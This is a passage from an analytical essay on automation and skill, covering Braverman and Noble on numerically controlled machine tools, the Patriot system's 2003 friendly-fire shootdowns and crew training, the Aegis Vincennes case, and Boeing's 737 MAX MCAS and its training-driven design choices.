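Babbage explained how manufacturers could save money. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith, looked at the same practice from the worker's side. He accepted that machinery raises output per worker in any kind of society, but argued that under capitalism managers also use it to move decisions from the workshop to the office. Workers who no longer plan their own work gradually lose the knowledge to do so, which makes them cheaper to employ and easier to control.

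Braverman's main recent example was numerical control, in which a coded program directs the machine tool. A machinist used to read the engineering drawing, decide how to make each cut and then make it. With numerical control, a programmer planned the cuts at a desk, a second worker punched the plan into paper tape, and a third tended the machine. Braverman says the tape puncher learned the job in days and earned hardly more than half a machinist's pay. For the machine operator, he cites one company's response to a University of Michigan survey. The company put the cost of training someone to make the same parts by conventional methods at 12 times the cost with numerical control. Braverman takes this to mean four months of training instead of four years. One response is weak evidence for that ratio, although he adds that experience supports it.

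Broader evidence came from James Bright of Harvard Business School, who studied 13 highly automated production systems in the 1950s, including an engine plant and a bakery. Bright ranked machines on a scale of 17 levels of mechanization. He concluded that operators needed more skill up to the fourth level, where they controlled a power tool themselves, and less after that. He was surprised by how little automation had raised skill, and his finding is somewhat more credible because he wrote for managers and did not oppose automation. Maintenance sometimes required new skills, but few workers needed them. One plant with 700 maintenance workers needed only three or four competent electronics repairmen per shift.

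Braverman conceded that machinists could write the programs themselves, because they already knew how to cut metal. He thought companies almost never let them do so because splitting the job made labor cheaper. He also expected engineers to favor machine designs that made the split easy.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a book that first appeared in 1984, describes a choice between two such designs.

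In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus along a template of the part. Devices on the machine converted its movements into electrical signals, and a recorder stored them on magnetic tape. When the tape played back, motors repeated the movements to cut another part. General Electric (GE) demonstrated a system in 1947 that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as accurate as any template-following machine on the market. Noble compares the method to later models of player piano, which reproduced a pianist's recorded performance.

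In numerical control, a programmer worked from the drawing rather than from a machinist's performance, and wrote down every movement of the machine in advance, including the speed and depth of each cut. Punched tape carried these instructions to a control unit, which drove the motors and used signals from the machine to check their progress. Noble compares this to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards. Programming was slow because the programmer had to anticipate everything, and someone still had to test the program on the machine and correct it.

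Both methods reduced the need for skilled labor. Harry Palmer, a manager at GE, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because one of them could make a tape that lower-paid workers would then run many times, in line with Babbage's principle. But every new part required a new recording, so the company would always need some machinists, and their union could more easily claim programming as its members' work. With numerical control, management could give the programming to office staff.

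### Why General Electric dropped record-playback

In January 1946 a strike closed all of GE's plants, and it ended in March with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. GE then set out to weaken the union and tighten discipline. Its engineers developed record-playback in Schenectady while these disputes were going on there.

Prospective customers had ordinary technical objections to GE's system. It copied any errors in the template, and the motor controls added errors during recording and again during playback. It contained about 200 vacuum tubes, which looked too complicated for a workshop. The engineers could not yet record slowly and play back fast. GE also offered it only to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted it never heard about it. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, later said that the failure to demonstrate a complete working system had put many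 people off.

Noble believes that the main obstacle to record-playback was its reliance on machinists. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output. Numerical control gave that control to management, Troup said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were deciding how much to produce, for example no more than eight finished steel rolls a day.

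These recollections come mostly from one company, and some date from thirty years later, but they are unusually direct evidence of motive. Noble also cites the economist Michael Piore, who surveyed 18 plants and 11 corporate headquarters. Almost all the engineers Piore interviewed distrusted hourly workers and admitted replacing them with machines whenever they had the discretion. One said he would do so even if the cost comparison slightly favored labor.

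Control and cost are hard to separate in this evidence. A manager who wants ten rolls a day instead of eight wants both control over the workers and cheaper steel. Piore's engineer is better evidence for Noble's view, because the engineer would have paid a little extra to depend less on his workers.

### The Air Force as customer

Numerical control might have remained an experiment for much longer without the US Air Force, which paid for the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that produced a working milling machine in 1952. Toolmakers showed little interest in building more because they did not know whether the machines would be profitable, had little experience with electronics, and expected any early design to become obsolete quickly.

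The Air Force then created a market. It had money to stockpile machine tools for a future war, and in the mid-1950s its officials changed the specifications for many of them to numerical control. They ordered 63 new machines and the conversion of 42 existing ones when only three systems existed. They put the machines in contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Jack Rosenberg, an engineer who designed one of the systems, estimated the total public cost at over $62 million. *Programmable Automation Industries*, part of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), also credits military procurement programs with helping to launch the industry.

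The first machines performed badly. Rosenberg called 1958, when they reached the factories, "the year of shock". Dirt, heat and vibration disrupted the electronics, and bad programs or poor maintenance tore several machines apart. In 1959 the machines were out of use about 80% of the time, partly because of breakdowns and partly because factories struggled to produce enough program tapes.

An aircraft company could tolerate such a machine because the government had paid for it. The company bore only part of the loss, as in the earlier cost comparison. The Air Force also expected its contractors to have modern equipment, so a company that refused the machines could lose its contracts. The early adoptions are therefore weak evidence of what manufacturers would have chosen with their own money.

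Even companies that paid for numerical control often could not tell whether it saved anything. Government auditors reported in 1975 that no absolute method existed for predicting all its costs. Many companies justified a purchase by the labor it would save, using assumptions they could easily adjust to get a favorable answer.

Interest in automatic controls for machine tools also had sources other than American military money. Hamilton (1997) examines four British projects from the mid-1950s to develop them, three by electronics companies and one by a traditional toolmaker. The British company EMI supplied the controls for one of the four systems that qualified for the Air Force's orders.

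### Parts too complex to machine by hand

The Air Force had a good technical reason to prefer numerical control. Aircraft designers wanted parts with compound curves, which bend in more than one direction at once. A machinist who calculates such a surface while cutting it works slowly, and any mistake can ruin the part. A programmer can work out the path beforehand, so the machine can follow it without stopping. Some parts required coordinated movement along five axes, which a person could not do by hand. Record-playback could not make these parts because it could only reproduce movements a machinist had already made.

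Military planners also wanted to be able to move production quickly between factories in wartime, which required compatible machines and programs. Neither reason has to do with disciplining workers.

But they do not explain why numerical control prevailed outside aerospace. Noble estimates that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs by hand. A cheaper system that recorded a machinist's work might have been enough for those jobs, but GE stopped trying to sell one after it accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control. Noble argues that each investment in numerical control made the recording system look less realistic.

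Numerical control later became a much better purchase. According to Braverman, the price of one transistor's worth of circuitry fell from $2 in 1965 to under three cents in 1971, and the circuits became more reliable and easier to repair. A workshop owner in the 1970s could have bought a numerically controlled machine because it was good value, whatever GE's managers had wanted in 1950.

### Who programmed the machines?

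If Braverman was right, programming should usually have moved to the office, leaving machine operators with less skilled jobs. Early surveys found some evidence of this. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, an article that preceded his book, Noble cites a late-1960s survey by Lundgren that found planning and control moving from the shop floor to the office. In Britain, a 1968 study by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept control of automatic machines, and their old pay scale, only where they did the programming by hand or by record-playback. He found just six record-playback machines in use.

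In its case studies of US firms, OTA found that numerically controlled machines were less challenging to operate than conventional ones, but that maintenance had become more challenging. The sociologist Bryn Jones questioned whether such findings amounted to a general law. His chapter *Destruction or redistribution of engineering skills* (1982) disagrees with Marxist writers who argued that capitalism necessarily tends to lower skill and tighten managerial control. Skill may instead be redistributed, as his title suggests. If a programmer takes over the planning of cuts from a machinist, the factory may need as much skill as before, although the machinist's job has become worse.

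The largest test came from Maryellen Kelley, a management researcher. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she used a 1986–87 survey of production managers at a random sample of US plants in 21 industries to study why some plants let blue-collar workers program machines and others did not. Technology and the product market alone did not explain the difference. Even after she allowed for those factors, small plants belonging to small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program.

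That result is evidence against the idea that numerical control always deskills workers. It fits a weaker version of Braverman's thesis, in which large organizations with separate planning departments use the machines to take work away from machinists. Kelley (1989) had already found in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* that white-collar and blue-collar workers often shared control of the machines.

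Smaller studies found similarly mixed results. Wilson and Buchanan (1988), in *The Effect of New Technology in the Engineering Industry*, found that computer numerical control, the later version with a computer built into the controls, both increased and reduced the use of skill at three companies. Chiles (1986) surveyed two groups of firms in North East England, one of 7 and one of 34, and reported that German firms made more use of shop-floor skill. The same kind of machine could evidently support different divisions of labor.

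Noble's account relies heavily on large aerospace and defense firms, which may be the least typical users. Kuttner, the president of a machining company, made this objection in an exchange of letters with Fallows in the New York Review of Books. He wrote that aerospace accounted for fewer than 10% of installed machines, and that workers in small job shops, which make parts to order, gained skill from the machines. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but Kelley's survey supports his claim about small firms. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history of the machines but found its claim about deskilling much less persuasive.

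Small firms were also slower to automate, which limits what their example can show. A study Kelley co-wrote found that more than half of US metalworking plants had no computer-controlled machinery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged* (1988). These machines made up 11% of the industry's machine tools, compared with Braverman's figure of at most 1% for numerical control in 1968.

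Reviews of the research did not settle the dispute. In *Automation and Skill*, Adler and Borys (1989) reviewed three generations of research on numerical control. In an earlier review, *Automation and skill*, Adler (1987) had concluded from the latest work in several countries that effective automation generally seemed to enhance human skills, provided that skill included things like broader responsibility. That conclusion is limited to effective automation. A company might get the best results from skilled operators and still hire unskilled ones because its managers want control or misjudge the work.

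In *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work* (1994), published five years after their review, Adler and Borys still described the findings as wide-ranging and confusing. They blamed this partly on a lack of large-sample studies that directly compared the level of mechanization with the character of the work, so they used the 1980 census to conduct one.

Averages can also mislead. *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers*, a later economics paper, warns that aggregate measures such as white-collar workers' share of wages may hide large differences among blue-collar workers. Surveys of who programs the machines leave out people who no longer have a job. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, write that computerized machine tools have been replacing semi-skilled workers since the 1970s. If a factory lays off its semi-skilled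 operators and teaches the remaining machinists to program, the average skill of its workforce rises even though the operators have lost their jobs.

### Skilled people beside the machine

Most designers of both systems expected that, once a tape existed, an unskilled worker could load the metal and unload the finished part. They underestimated how much conditions vary from one part to the next. Tools wear, temperatures change, and two pieces of the same metal may cut differently. A machinist working by hand adjusts for this, often without thinking. The tape contained only what the programmer had foreseen or what the machinist had happened to do during the recording.

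Mistakes in the program could be expensive. Edward Miller of Western Electric said that numerical control "makes errors with greater authority than anything we are accustomed to." Noble attributes many of these errors to gaps in formal knowledge of how metal behaves when cut, not to programmers' carelessness. Moving programming to an office could not fill those gaps, so companies still depended on workers' experience to keep production going.

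One supplier, Bendix, changed its design accordingly. It had built complex controls for Air Force work, and in 1965 it set up a separate program to develop controls for ordinary commercial customers. The result, Dynapoint, was simpler and cheaper, and it let the operator override every machine function. It sold well. The lower price no doubt helped, but these customers were spending their own money, and they bought a machine that let the operator intervene. The override was useful only if the operator knew enough about cutting metal to tell when to use it.

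## Patriot air defense: automation and shorter crew training

Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, uses rule-based software. The software compares each object on the radar with criteria that programmers wrote in advance, such as speed and flight path, and labels it as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew can overrule the software, but the Army cut crew training after the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

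The fullest account is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and investigated the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army should have expected the shootdowns. He knows the system very well, but he had warned the Army about it in 1992, so he has a stake in that conclusion. Most later accounts draw on his work.

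### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Two operators in a van control a Patriot battery's engagements. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at the threats the software selects unless a person stops it. In either mode, the operators can abort a missile in flight.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that his company had adapted the rules for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard's targets were at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, and failing to fire could do far more harm than firing by mistake. Once a person had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer did almost everything else.

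Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly among enemy aircraft and several kinds of missile. A jet descending toward its base can briefly look like a missile diving at a target. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases like this. A person with enough time and expertise might judge such a case correctly, but automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

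### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use Patriot. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the official guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept it available for emergencies in a war with the Soviet Union.

Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control every step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles. The Army was delighted with the results, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

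The war also gave the Army a strong reason to fear missing a missile. In the war's last days, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) reports that Patriot failed to intercept the Scud because of a timing error that developed when the computer ran for long periods. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

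According to Hawley, the Army was confident after the war and became complacent. It staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. He warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

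Tests going back to the 1980s showed that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw write in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014) that software upgrades did not fix the problem and that training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

### The first shootdown

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry, which found many contributing causes.

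The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked one of the codes for identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a radio query to show it is friendly. Their equipment for a second, encrypted code was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.

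As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The display showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried its IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defense. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

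The ministry says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to radio another unit. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

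The inquiry described the crew as fully trained and found that they had followed the rules for self-defense. But their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms, so they could operate the system as the Army required but had been taught little about checking its output.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to add a check before firing. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

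About ten days after the first shootdown, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it turned on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

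Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the software recommended firing and an operator approved the recommendation without independently examining the available information. The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire, but in both, no one established that the missile was real before the launch.

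An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what that meant. The standby procedure was only days old, so no course could have covered it, but someone who thoroughly understood automatic mode might still have realized what the order would do.

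Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged during the invasion were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The other nine were ballistic missiles. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements by including a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot attacked the battery, without causing casualties.

### What a Patriot crew needs to know

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, as laboratory experiments on vigilance also suggest. He did not think the Army could solve the problem by telling crews to pay attention.

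Hawley also rejected the idea that more automation means less training. An operator who controls a weapon directly can learn a sequence of steps, but a supervisor must know how the software classifies objects, when it tends to be wrong, and what else could produce the same symbol on the screen. The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. He notes that crews trained this way, like the software, fail in situations that nobody planned for.

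Automation can also make these skills harder to learn. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out that operators of manual systems can progress from simple situations to difficult ones. An automated system does the simple work itself and may hide the information from which a novice would learn to recognize patterns. They ask whether operators should first train on less automated equipment, but leave the question open.

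The same report compares how long people trained before working unsupervised:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28–40 months |

All these times include on-the-job experience, and the US Patriot figures are estimates from people familiar with the training. More than half of the US enlisted course covered maintenance, not air battles. The comparison shows that other organizations thought similar work needed much longer preparation, but it does not establish that longer preparation prevents shootdowns, because it includes no error rates for the Israeli crews.

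Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." If a crew approves whatever the software recommends, semi-automatic mode leads to the same shots as automatic mode, a few seconds later. The Tornado shootdown is a fairly close example, since the Patriot crew queried the aircraft's IFF but then accepted the software's label. Hawley adds that the military's requirement for "positive human control" had little effect because officials thought having somebody at the console was enough to meet it.

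### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted first. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war.

The Army later accepted that the software could be wrong. It added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the software's labels. It also tested a new command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van.

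Brookings describes a later Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may still use automatic mode and typically do. This rule would not have protected either of the aircraft lost in 2003, because it works only if the software recognizes aircraft as aircraft. The software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and when the interceptor hit the F/A-18, the software was tracking a nonexistent ballistic missile.

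Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that most of its changes were additions to old courses. It still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley also reports that in tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

Some evidence suggested that better training was feasible. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw report positive results from a demonstration in which expert instructors took members of a working Patriot unit through difficult cases. But the Army had a much better system for correcting faulty equipment than faulty training. In 2007, Hawley explained that when a test revealed a hardware problem, the manager responsible for the equipment had to submit a plan to fix it. The Army's independent evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a similar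 plan from the commands responsible for training. Officials could call a problem a training issue, release the software and leave the problem unsolved.

### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis, a ship-based system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles, can do much the same things as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that organizations can use similar automation in very different ways.

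| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting in which a person must authorize fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| Setting in which the system fires unless stopped | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |
| Institutional preference | Trust the system | Leave decisions to people |
| People who identify a target | A crew of two in a van | Several qualified sailors |

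Navy training documents warned sailors that the identification equipment might fail and made them responsible for the result. On this account, the Army could have kept the same technology and still expected its crews to question it.

The comparison is suggestive but has weaknesses. A warship has room for a larger team than a van, so some of the staffing difference may have nothing to do with attitudes toward automation. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's own disaster with Aegis. And the skepticism in the manual has limits, since under its instructions sailors who are short of time and cannot get a correct IFF response must assume the contact is an enemy.

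That disaster happened on July 3, 1988, in the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when an Iranian airliner took off and flew toward it. Aegis correctly showed the plane climbing, as a departing airliner would. The crew reported it as a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation and conclude that training people to be skeptical of a system does not guarantee that they will read it correctly. The crew did act against correct output, but they may not have done so out of distrust. According to Ding, the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued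 unsuccessfully for a direct indicator in the 1970s.

Ding also describes a possible mix-up in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If that is what happened, some of the crew believed the computer too readily. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

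The Navy then spent more than a decade researching training. It concluded that crews needed practice making decisions outside their routine drills, and that it should train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley recommended much the same for Patriot.

### Other explanations for the 2003 shootdowns

Faulty identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment explains much of the first shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a reply from the Tornado to the encrypted query would have prevented it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, since exercises had already revealed it. IFF explains less about the second shootdown, which began with a missile track that matched no real object.

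Ding puts most of the blame on how the military buys software. Patriot's contractor, Raytheon, worked from requirements the Army set at the start, and soldiers had little chance to comment until the system was almost finished. By then it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design, so known faults remained in the software for years. Hawley makes a similar complaint.

Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the IFF problems left them with too little time and information to overrule the software. That is plausible if the crew that shot down the Tornado had 10 seconds to decide, but less so if it had a minute, given the British finding that a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. His argument is also weaker for the second case, in which knowing more about automatic mode could have changed the order.

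The share of engagements that are mistakes also depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. Brookings cites the Defense Science Board's count of 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war, compared with nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third would have been wrong. An error rate of 18% of engagements is therefore possible even if the software classified almost every aircraft correctly.

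The Army deployed Patriot expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have made automatic firing much safer compared with manual firing. Because few attacks came, crews had more reason to doubt a warning of an incoming missile. They could have allowed for this if they had been told how many sorties were being flown and trained to consider false alarms. The number of sorties helps explain why the software's errors mattered so much, but it also strengthens the case for better-prepared crews.

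Patriot's two kinds of error also hurt different people. A missile that Patriot failed to stop could kill the battery's crew or the troops they were protecting, as at Dhahran, while false alarms killed aircrew from other services. As in the earlier comparison, the Army did not bear all the harm from firing by mistake, at least until the Air Force restricted its use of the weapon. This gave commanders a reason to favor quick firing even if they thought their crews were well trained.

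### Did automation cause the training cuts?

The training cuts followed the Army's success with automatic mode in 1991, but this does not prove that the success caused them. The best direct evidence is an officer's explanation, which Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw paraphrase as "We thought that automation did not require well-trained crews." In 2007, Hawley also wrote that Patriot's developers had assumed automation would reduce training requirements. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists this belief among several common myths about military automation.

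A statement by one unnamed officer, made more than a decade after the cuts began, is weak evidence for a claim about an entire army. Hawley co-wrote all the works that report the belief, and he had argued against it since 1992. The sources do not give the length of Patriot training before the cuts, so they don't show how large the cuts were or whether less automated parts of the Army made similar ones. The whole Army shrank by more than a third in the decade after the Cold War, which could have reduced training in any branch.

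The crews' inexperience also came partly from the Army's usual practice of putting new soldiers into key crew positions and soon moving them elsewhere. Even without any cuts, training would have become less adequate, because the software grew more complex with each upgrade and the courses did not keep pace.

Belief in automation probably contributed to the training cuts, but nobody has shown that the Army would have trained its crews better if Patriot had been less automated. The case is also weak evidence that organizations knowingly accept more errors to reduce the skill they need. The Army turned to automatic mode because people were too slow to stop ballistic missiles, and its leaders thought the 1991 war had proved the system reliable. They cut training because they expected few errors for crews to catch.

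## The Boeing 737 MAX: avoiding simulator training

Boeing first set a limit on pilot training for the 737 MAX airliner and then designed the aircraft to stay within it, whereas the Army cut Patriot crews' training after it had come to trust the automation. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated function on the MAX, later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. The pilots were already fully qualified to fly the 737, so the saving was only the cost of teaching them about a new automated function, which is less than replacing experts with novices would save.

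The main source on the training decisions is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence on training comes from Boeing emails and a letter from Southwest Airlines, which are harder to dismiss than the committee's judgments.

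### What airlines stood to save

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put new engines on its 737 NG (Next Generation). An airline could then schedule the same pilot on an NG in the morning and the new version, the MAX, in the afternoon. Southwest had built its business around the 737, which simplified its maintenance, pilot training and scheduling, according to HeraldNet's *Southwest Airlines orders 100 Boeing 737 Max planes*.

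The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has five levels of training for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft. At Level A, pilots may only have to read about the differences. Level B can be a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted no more than 16 hours at Level B. The FAA eventually approved a course it estimated would take about two hours.

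In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If each pair of pilots had needed one three-hour session and every simulator had run 20 hours a day, training would have taken Southwest 250 days and American 315, even with the simulators used for nothing else.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX "interchangeably" for any reason. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than 10 hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also reimburse the direct costs of training beyond 10 hours. The House committee describes this as a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. It puts Boeing's exposure at $200 million for Southwest's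 200 firm orders, and nearly $400 million if its 191 options are included. The detailed terms are less clear, because pilots who had completed a simulator course might then have been able to fly both versions interchangeably, and Boeing could have argued that it owed only the training costs.

Boeing made the same promise publicly in a July 2014 press release, which said that NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. The FAA did not decide the question until August 2016.

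### A training limit as a design requirement

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes an estimate of airspeed that pilots can compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected the proposal partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training.

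The target also gave two Boeing employees a reason to assume a skill that they doubted younger pilots had. In 2014 Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who dealt with the FAA on training, was discussing checklists with a colleague. He suggested presenting one technique for trimming the aircraft (adjusting it to hold its position without constant pressure on the controls) as a basic and intuitive skill. The colleague feared that younger pilots who relied on automation no longer had that skill. Forkner replied that this was probably true, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

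Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee they wanted the two versions to be alike for safety. A pilot who switches between aircraft on the same day is less likely to make mistakes if both handle the same way. That justifies making the aircraft similar, but not leaving pilots uninformed about the remaining differences. Both men also said they knew little about the Southwest contract, so the penalty itself may not have influenced the engineers, but the training target did.

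### What MCAS did

Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance weaken, although the rules required it to increase smoothly. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't fix the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

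The first version also activated only at unusually high acceleration. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without such acceleration, and dropped that condition. It also raised the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from one sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down hard, and to do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

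In December 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Teal had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis afterward.

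Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that Boeing had not classed an MCAS failure as critical because it assumed pilots would intervene. Boeing therefore relied on pilots, rather than a second sensor, to guard against a failure. There is no direct evidence that Boeing used one sensor to reduce training. The goal of avoiding simulator training did harm less directly, by discouraging Boeing from telling pilots about a system whose failures it expected them to correct.

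### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabilizer. That description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. But an international review of the certification found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognize.

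On March 30, 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud over what he had told the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

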